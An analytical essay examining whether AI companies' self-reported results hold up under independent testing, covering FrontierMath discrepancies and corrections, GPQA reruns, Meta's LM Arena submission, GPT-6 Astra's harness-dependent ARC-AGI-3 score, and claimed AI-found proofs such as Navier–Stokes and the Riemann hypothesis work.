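OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch reported that the model had scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The gap was even wider for the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI had claimed, in numbers it called provisional, that o3-mini solved more than 32% of the problems on the first attempt with high reasoning effort and a tool for running Python code, but Epoch measured 11%.

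OpenAI's December results for o3 also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Most of the coverage was about the 25% score.

Epoch's notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* list three possible reasons its results differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a better harness or more test-time compute, or the results may have differed because OpenAI tested its models on a set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290.

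The change in problems can't explain the whole gap for o3 if the later set kept the earlier problems. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. Epoch left ten problems out of its later set because it had made them public. Even if all ten were among those 45 and o3 failed every new problem, it would have scored 35 out of 290, or about 12%, which is above the 10% that Epoch measured. For o3-mini the same calculation gives about 16%, against a measured 11%. These assumptions are extreme, because o3 would presumably have solved some of the new problems.

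A fourth explanation is that OpenAI released a different o3 from the one it had tested in December. According to *Nobody's Perfect*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark and had tested the earlier version, said that every released version of o3 was smaller. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reported that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more generally useful. This probably explains some of o3's drop in score. It is a weaker explanation for o3-mini's, because OpenAI published that model's score in its release announcement.

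Extra attempts could also raise a score substantially. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that when OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath 16 times and Epoch graded the answers, the model solved 27% of the problems in an average run and 49% in at least one run. The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggested that OpenAI had given its models several tries in some experiments, along with tools and more time to think. But extra attempts can't explain the claim for o3-mini, which was about first attempts. Access to Python alone can't explain it either, since Epoch's harness also provides Python.

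That leaves the quality of the harness and the amount of test-time compute as the most likely causes of the gap for o3-mini. In 2025 Epoch's standard harness limited a model to 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per problem. When Epoch raised the limit tenfold for GPT-5, the score rose from 25% to 29%, and some of that increase may have been chance. If o3-mini had also gained only 4 points, most of its gap would remain. To produce the rest, OpenAI would have needed a setup considerably stronger than Epoch's harness with the limit raised, and outsiders can't confirm that it used one.

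The low scores Epoch measured are evidence against the most serious suspicion, that OpenAI trained its models on the answers. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has solutions to 237 of the 290 problems. The released o3 scored 10%, or 29 correct answers, so it got at least 208 of those 237 wrong. A model that had memorised the solutions could have repeated them without a powerful harness or much computing power.

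Epoch tested the version of o3 that customers could use, so its 10% result was more useful to them than the 25% reported for the December version, but it doesn't show whether that earlier score was accurate.

### The held-out test on Tier 4

In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks. Two are public. OpenAI has the questions and solutions for 28 of the other 48, and Epoch withholds the remaining 20. For the original problems (Tiers 1–3), OpenAI has every question and Epoch withholds only some of the solutions. If access gave OpenAI's models an unfair advantage, they should do better on the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI has than on the 20 it doesn't.

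In October 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported two runs of GPT-5 Pro. The model solved six problems in each run, and eight different problems in total. Five of the eight were held out. Since 20 of the 48 problems were held out, equal solve rates would predict

**8 × 20/48 ≈ 3.3**

held-out problems among the eight. GPT-5 Pro solved more of them than that, so its results show no advantage from access.

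Eight solved problems are too few to rule out an advantage from access, though. If both groups were equally hard and access made no difference, there would be an 18% chance that five or more of the eight were held out. The chance of exactly five would be 13.5%, compared with 2.9% if access doubled the odds of solving a problem. The likelihood ratio is about 4.7, which is fair evidence against an advantage that large. If access raised the odds by only a quarter, the chance of exactly five would be 8.9% and the ratio would be 1.5, which is only weak evidence against a small advantage.

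Epoch AI later published the same comparison for two newer models in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and in its post on GPT-5.4.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, in either of two runs | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
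| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI correctly concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's result showed "no evidence of over-fitting", which here would mean doing well on familiar problems without being equally good at new ones. But if the two groups were equally hard and access had no effect, a gap at least as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's, in either direction, would occur only about 3% of the time. Lack of access can't have helped the model, so the held-out problems are probably easier. With so few problems, even a random split could put most of the easier ones in one group.

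If the held-out problems were easier, they could hide an advantage from access. Suppose that without access GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved 9% of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 50% of the 20 held-out problems. If access had doubled its success on the 28, it would have scored 18% and 50%, which is what Epoch found. The three Tier 4 results also aren't three independent tests, because they come from successive models by one company on the same 48 problems.

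A better test would compare an OpenAI model with one from a company that has never had the solutions. If an Anthropic model with a similar overall score also solved 18% of one group and 50% of the other, that would suggest the groups differ in difficulty and access to the solutions helped OpenAI little. If it did equally well on both groups, the gap would have to come from OpenAI's models.

Only the comparison on Tiers 1–3 points towards an advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on those whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld. This comparison is also the most trustworthy in one respect, because Epoch says it chose at random which solutions to withhold. However, Epoch noted that the difference wasn't statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Epoch had withheld only 53 of these solutions, so the 95% confidence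 interval runs from about 5 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of the others. The results are therefore weak evidence either for or against a moderate advantage.

### The 2026 corrections

All of those comparisons used a version of FrontierMath that contained many mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a second version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

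Epoch had expected far fewer errors. At the launch, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In October 2025, Epoch put the original error rate at 7% and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. The true rate was at least six times Epoch's estimate. That October, 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 remained unsolved in every run Epoch had on record, and it now seems likely that some of them had a wrong answer in the key or a faulty question.

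Secrecy made these mistakes harder to find. Thousands of mathematicians could have checked a public benchmark for errors, but publishing the problems would have let every developer train on them. Epoch needed OpenAI's written consent even to share them privately with another group of checkers. Readers can therefore have to trust that a benchmark's answer key is right even when the benchmark is well protected against contamination.

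The errors provide another way to check for memorised answers. A model that had learned the old answer key would have earned marks for repeating its mistakes and lost them when Epoch made the corrections. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that scores instead rose across the board and the rankings stayed similar. This is only modest evidence against memorisation, because a large general rise could hide a few lost marks. Epoch could test more directly by checking whether OpenAI's models had given the old key's wrong answers more often than other companies' models had. A single match could mean that the model had made the same mistake as the problem's author, but many matches would be hard to explain unless it had seen the key.

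When Epoch released the corrected benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, even though Anthropic didn't have OpenAI's exclusive access. OpenAI may still have gained something from that access.

OpenAI still funds FrontierMath, and Epoch now says so on the benchmark's pages and in posts about new scores. It also discloses payments from other companies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Epoch said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the results however the model performed. It then published Grok 4's Tier 4 score of 2%, which is one problem out of 48. Connection errors had spoiled eight of the model's attempts, so the score may be somewhat too low.

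## Whether self-reported benchmark scores survive independent tests

OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score for o3 that was more than twice what Epoch AI measured on the released model. Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, an older and simpler benchmark, have held up well. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are too hard for most people without graduate training in the subject. Epoch compared published scores for eight models, each from a different developer, with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of them.

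| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
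| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in Epoch's score. For GPT-5, Epoch divided the gap of 1.2 points by the standard error of 2.2, which gives 0.55. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 59% of the time. Epoch's threshold for significance was a gap that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, or about two standard errors. A published score could therefore have been 4 points above Epoch's for GPT-5, or 6 points above it for Opus 4.1, and still have passed. Publishing the best of eight runs, as in the earlier example, adds about 4 points.

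Pooling the models gives a tighter limit on how much the scores were inflated. Mistral published no GPQA score, so Epoch used an outside tester's figure that the company had endorsed. Six of the other seven scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average excess was 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points. These developers may have inflated their scores slightly or not at all, but an average inflation of 5 points is very unlikely.

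Epoch's test is probably too lenient, though. The size of the standard errors suggests that they mostly reflect chance in which questions ended up on the benchmark, but the developers and Epoch used the same questions. Honestly reported scores should therefore agree more closely than the test requires, and an analysis that removed this source of chance might show that the small excess is real.

A rerun also can't detect contamination, which would raise Epoch's score as much as the developer's. GPQA's questions are public, so models may have been trained on them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers have documented contamination across widely used tests. Epoch's comparison is good evidence that developers reported their GPQA results fairly, but it doesn't show that the models are as good at science as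 the scores suggest.

### Meta's two versions of Maverick

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has the largest excess in Epoch's table, though chance could easily explain it. A more famous result for the same model did not hold up in independent tests. LM Arena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a leaderboard that shows visitors two anonymous answers to their own questions and lets them vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

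In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model entered the LM Arena leaderboard in second place. Meta accurately stated in its announcement that an experimental chat version had earned the score. But Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it was different from the model that people could download, which came 32nd when LM Arena tested it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LM Arena let a few companies test versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. In the three months before it released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a leaderboard for images. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard in the same period, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

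To measure how much private testing can raise a score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model without telling LM Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked like good candidates for release, and these scored 1059 and 1097. A company that published only the better score would have gained 17 points with the identical copies, entirely by luck, and 38 with the different versions.

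Luck can explain only part of Maverick's success. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and LM Arena had measured each with the same precision, the best score would have been about 22 points too high on average. With four models to every 17 points, a 22-point gain would raise a model five or six places. Most of the 30-place fall therefore probably came from a real difference between the two versions.

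*The Leaderboard Illusion* is less reliable on how much a company gains by testing many versions. It gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that had entered its own models and thought LM Arena was showing them to too few voters. They disclosed this, and anyone with a model to enter could repeat the experiment with identical copies.

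Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he was leaving the company that its Llama 4 benchmark results "were fudged a little bit", The Decoder reported. He said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier blamed differences between cloud services for outsiders' failure to reproduce the scores, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

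LeCun was about to start his own company and had other complaints about Meta, so he wasn't a neutral witness. His claim about swapping models fits what LM Arena found, but he also implied that Meta did this on other benchmarks, and the public evidence for that is mainly his word. On GPQA, Epoch came within 3 points of the published score, which suggests that any swap there gained Meta little. Al-Dahle's explanation is plausible for some of the failed reruns, but it can't account for the leaderboard result, because Meta had submitted a different model there.

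### Why outsiders' scores are often lower

SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found a larger average gap than Epoch did. Across 194 pairs of scores for the same model on the same benchmark, the developer's score was on average 5.0 points higher than the third party's (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

That result is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. A language model did much of the matching, including deciding whether "GPT-5 (high)" on one list was the same model as "gpt-5-high" on another. SPAR Research's *How We Built This* lists 27 problems with the method, including a bias in which versions of a model the researchers selected. It also calls a gap of 0.2 points "typical" of the average, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5. Most pairs may nearly agree while a minority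 differ widely, or the page may contain a mistake.

Few scores get an independent check. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When different organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 comparisons (52%). Reuel and colleagues don't say whose scores were usually higher, and their 5% threshold makes no allowance for chance, which can easily move the score on a short test by several points.

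An outsider's lower score can be wrong. Many outsiders reach models through hosting companies, and a newsletter from Epoch AI describes tests in which some hosts returned empty answers, cut answers short or refused requests because of traffic limits. If a tester counts these failures as wrong answers, the host's errors lower the model's score. Such errors affect new models most, and readers most want independent scores in the weeks after a launch.

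The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, can affect a score more than the host does. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software faults, which requires tools for reading files and running code. Changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. By contrast, when Epoch's staff tried different prompts and settings on GPQA Diamond with one of OpenAI's open models, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain.

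Outsiders usually lack the information needed to copy a developer's harness. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and a third party had reported a score. The third parties supplied on average 17% of the basic settings needed for a rerun, such as the limit on answer length, and the developers supplied none.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A score can mislead even if an outsider measures it correctly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. A model scores higher if it needs few moves compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games, using two harnesses and six settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores.

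| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness using OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness saves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it grows long. With this harness, Astra with its reasoning setting at "none" beat its best result on the standard harness by 34 points.

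OpenAI said at the launch that Astra had saturated the benchmark, or reached its ceiling, with 99.9%. That is the highest of the six scores on the more favourable harness. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's figure for the maximum setting, so the company may have switched to a better run before publishing. The two figures differ by about one point, far less than the 37-point difference due to the choice of harness.

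OpenAI had argued for its preferred settings before Astra existed. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), two of its staff complained that the official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long game. When they changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They argued that the new settings were closer to real use because ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, already keep the reasoning and condense the history.

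This is a fair argument about what a customer will experience. Astra's 99.9% is the better guide for someone building a product with those features, which are documented and open to any developer, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It's a poor guide to how far Astra leads other models, because most of their scores come from the standard harness. TNW adds that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, after scoring 30.2% without it.

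Much of the press nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had done so. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement over Sol. When both models keep their reasoning, the closest available comparison is 99.9% to 38.3%, although OpenAI itself measured Sol's score, on a different set of games.

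OpenAI drew a larger conclusion from Astra than ARC Prize did. Its president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI also quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called Astra "the best model we've ever tested". In its post, ARC Prize agreed that the progress was real but wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It said a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, but that even a perfect score would not prove a model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

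Live Science wrote that results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis contradicted OpenAI's, because Astra and Sol both scored 61 on the firm's combined index. The index averages many tests, so the tie is a reason to doubt that Astra was better at everything, but it doesn't show that any of OpenAI's scores was false. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private test sets, as TNW reported, so both scores of 61 come from the older version.

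### Chan's catalogue, two years later

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, described many of these methods in 2024. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, he wrote that the headline claims in launch announcements often mislead but that specific claims about benchmark scores are "almost always correct". Epoch's GPQA comparison supports the second claim, and Astra's 99.9% is a good example of both.

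One of his examples was unequal prompting. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, when prompted to write out its reasoning. OpenAI listed this result beside rival models' scores from tests without such a prompt. GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same conditions as the rivals. The caption mentioned the prompt for GPT-4o, but not that the other models were tested without it.

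Companies can also compare their models with weak competitors. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, though OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where Chan could find scores for both. After using the models himself, Chan still thought Claude 3 was slightly better than any GPT-4 model, so Anthropic may have reached the right conclusion from a bad comparison. He also noticed that OpenAI's post on GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's announcement, and suspected that GPT-4o had done worse on the other four.

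Developers still compare models tested under unequal conditions. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download. Developers reran the rival models under the same setup as their own in only eight of the reports, while 22 reports took at least some rivals' scores from other reports. The sample includes a model from 2023, so it covers recent years, not only 2026.

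When a company tests its rivals' models, readers have to trust its choice of settings. After Astra's launch, OpenAI changed the FrontierMath score listed on its page for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, according to Fortune's comparison of archived copies, which TNW summarised. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the version, harness and run. That may be true, but a reader who saw the page while it showed 78% would have thought Anthropic's model several points worse. Some of the other edits favoured Anthropic. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain any change to a published figure.

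That announcement is less clearly an example of comparison with an outdated model, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 only two days before Astra. Nobody seems to have counted how often companies still omit unflattering benchmarks, though *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) lists the practice among the continuing risks.

System cards could settle some of these doubts by describing each test properly, but Astra's doesn't always do so. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers who also worked on *Evaluation Cards*, said the Astra card's section on OpenAI's internal test for false statements didn't even give the number of questions.

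### Three model reports against a reporting standard

STREAM is a checklist of what a developer should disclose about a test of chemical or biological knowledge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. The best-described test in the o3 report met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

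Taken together, the reports did better. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part, so each company could improve by copying the others. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion about risk.

In one case the choice of test format hid an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology in which a model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder form in which the model must pick every correct answer. In that form o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. A reader of that report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at a skill that could help someone make a weapon.

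Chan found a similar effect in OpenAI's earlier study of whether GPT-4 could help people plan a biological attack. The company treated the five stages of the task as separate tests and used a much stricter threshold for statistical significance, which none of the results met. When Chan considered the task as a whole, he found that GPT-4's help was statistically significant, which suggests that even an honest report can understate a dangerous ability.

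Reed and colleagues assessed only three reports, using a standard that all three researchers had helped to write. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before publishing. As in Chaudhury's audit, a poor result doesn't mean a company's claims were wrong.

### A possible explanation for the mixed record

These cases suggest that developers' scores hold up better when the test leaves little room for choice and the tested model is the one the public can use. This is an inference from a handful of examples, not a finding of any of the studies. GPQA Diamond, where a tester only has to ask multiple-choice questions and record the answers, meets both conditions, and the published scores agreed with Epoch's. On LM Arena, the test was the same for everyone, but Meta submitted a different model from the one it released. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model was tested with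 a different harness. For o3 on FrontierMath, the model had changed and the harness probably had too.

Incentives could produce the same pattern. By 2025 GPQA was a routine test that many outsiders reran, so a company had little to gain from inflating its score and a good chance of being caught. Leaderboard rankings and records on new benchmarks attract far more attention. If incentives are the cause, self-reported scores on standard tests of public models would also become unreliable once a company needed a record on them.

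A good experiment would test both the version of a model that a company announced and the version it released, each with the company's harness and with a neutral one. If differences in version and harness explain the gap between published and independent scores, the announced version should reproduce the published score in the company's harness, and the other combinations would show how much of any gap comes from the model and how much from the harness. A gap that remained with the announced version and the company's harness would suggest selective reporting or an error by one of the testers. The experiment would be hard to run because companies rarely keep the announced version available after they replace it.

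An easier check would be to sort the 194 pairs in SPAR Research's data into those from simple question-and-answer tests and those from tests that need tools, then compare the average gaps. The width of the published interval implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the pairs split evenly, the comparison would be accurate to within about 3 points, enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. Sorting the pairs again by whether the company had featured the score in its launch announcement would help separate the effect of incentives from the effect of the test.

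## Mathematical results claimed for unreleased models

A benchmark score can change with the harness or the model version, but a proof is valid or invalid regardless of who found it or how many attempts it took. An AI company can therefore let outsiders check an unreleased model's results by publishing the mathematics. In July 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's top model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about polynomials. Anyone with algebra software can check such a counterexample by multiplying out the polynomials, but it is much harder to check how the model found it.

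### The 2025 Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition, school students write proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, announced that an unreleased model had solved five of that year's problems under the same time limits, without tools or internet access. OpenAI published the proofs. Three former Olympiad medallists had marked them for the company and agreed on a score of 35 out of 42.

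That was the lowest score that earned a gold medal, so one point fewer would have meant silver. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind pointed this out and argued that nobody could claim a medal without using the organisers' marking guidelines, which are not public. His employer was a rival of OpenAI and announced two days later that the organisers' own markers had given 35 points to a version of its Gemini model. But Luong objected more to the medal claim than to the mathematics. Anyone with the training could read OpenAI's proofs, and nobody appears to have found a serious mistake in them.

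Terence Tao was more concerned about the test conditions. He wrote that students who would normally miss a bronze medal might win gold if they had several days, worked as a team, or had a leader who submitted only their best attempt and withdrew if none was good enough. He said he wouldn't comment on self-reported competition results unless the company had disclosed its method in advance. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisers couldn't confirm how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped the models.

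Tests of a public model soon gave Tao's argument some support. MathArena, an academic project that tests models on new competition problems, gave the same six problems to several public models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, too few for bronze. Within days, researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that the same model could solve five of the six with a harness that made it check and revise its drafts. OpenAI's proofs were real, but readers couldn't tell from them how much of the result came from a better model and how much from a better harness or more test-time compute.

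### Ten Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and had partial results on another eleven. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, objected at once. As The Decoder reported, "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers who had repeated the claim admitted the mistake.

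GPT-5 had been public since August, so outsiders could test the model themselves. But Bloom corrected Weil using the published papers and the meaning of "open" on his own website. He could not have done so if OpenAI had said that an unreleased model had solved ten difficult problems without identifying them.

The episode looks more like carelessness than lying, because a false claim about a public list was almost certain to be caught. Much of the confusion came from the word "found", which can mean either proving a solution or looking one up. The Decoder wrote that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase. GPT-5's actual contribution, searching the literature, was still useful, and Tao thought such searches were the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

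### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

On 31 August 2026 Alpöge posted "Augustus Mirabilis" on X. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, people at OpenAI took this to mean that Anthropic had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Nobody could check the hint, but the next day it prompted OpenAI to set a powerful unreleased model to work on such problems, at a cost of millions of dollars. The rumours about Anthropic turned out to be false.

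The project produced a result within a week. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof about the equations that describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The proof describes a flow that does so under a smooth outside force. The prize rules allow such a force, but the proof left open whether a flow can break down without one.

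OpenAI released a written proof and a version in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two and found that they didn't match. In one lemma, or intermediate result, the Lean code proved a weaker statement than the written proof did. A successful check of the code therefore didn't confirm the written proof, though readers could easily have assumed it did. When the researchers asked OpenAI's Astra model about the lemma, its answer matched their finding.

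Suppose a paper says a quantity stays below 1, while the code proves only that it stays below 2, which is enough for the rest of the code. The code would still prove the theorem, but it would not confirm the paper's bound of 1, which later steps in the paper might depend on.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported in November that Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, thinks OpenAI's code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the check of the code doesn't establish that the explanation written for people is correct. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof of breakdown without an outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* noted at the time that nobody outside their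 team had checked it.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that those without could contain errors. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports downloading all the Lean proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, though he didn't understand any of them. This kind of checking once took specialist referees, and an amateur can now do it in his spare time. But it couldn't establish that each file proved the theorem described in its manuscript, and the Navier–Stokes paper had problems on this point.

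Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the 722 manuscripts are correct. Experts could get a good estimate by checking a random sample. If they checked 60 and found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the manuscripts had one, because if 5% did, a random sample of 60 would have less than a 5% chance of containing none.

Readers also can't calculate the model's success rate from the number 722 without knowing how many problems it attempted. A mathematical advisory panel that OpenAI created recommended that companies publish information on how they selected the problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. The panel also wanted companies to pay experts to analyse the results and to stop giving chosen individuals early access, partly because a company could benefit from those people's reputations.

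On 26 October OpenAI said that an unreleased model had put Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, on a firm mathematical footing. It gave five physicists early access to the 1,147-page proof but withheld it from the public, who had only OpenAI's word for the result for 15 days. On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that they had checked that the code addressed the right problem but didn't claim to fully understand the written proof, which was still secret. The result covers only the first half of the Yang–Mills prize problem.

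Once the Lean code was public, outsiders could check the Yang–Mills result without using the model, reading the written proof or relying on the committee's reputation. They still needed someone who understood the physics to confirm that the code contained the right theorem.

### Anthropic's summer attempt at the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how far the actual count of primes strays from the expected count. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised that figure to 67.2%.

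Even a figure of 100% wouldn't have settled the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* explained that because there are infinitely many zeros, exceptions could exist and still make up a vanishing share of the total. But Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that this by-product of Claude's attempt was further evidence that AI can do "interesting mathematical research" as well as solve specific problems people give it.

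Anthropic disclosed an unusual amount about how Claude reached its result. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, told it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. After Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, while he sent messages such as "keep going". The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. OpenAI reported about 130 billion for Navier–Stokes, roughly 4,000 times as many.

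Anthropic also published Claude's paper, a Lean proof and detailed transcripts, so readers could check both the result and much of the account of how it was found. Two of Anthropic's own mathematicians, including Alpöge, validated the paper, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it on short notice. The 650 failures were all on this problem, though, so they don't show how many other open problems Anthropic's staff had given Claude without success.

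### What Lean can check

Alpöge began his own work on the hypothesis in earnest on 6 October and had a proof by 16 November. He published it four days later as Lean code, with a four-page note and no conventional paper. He had asked Claude to write the argument out in words, but it produced more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'".

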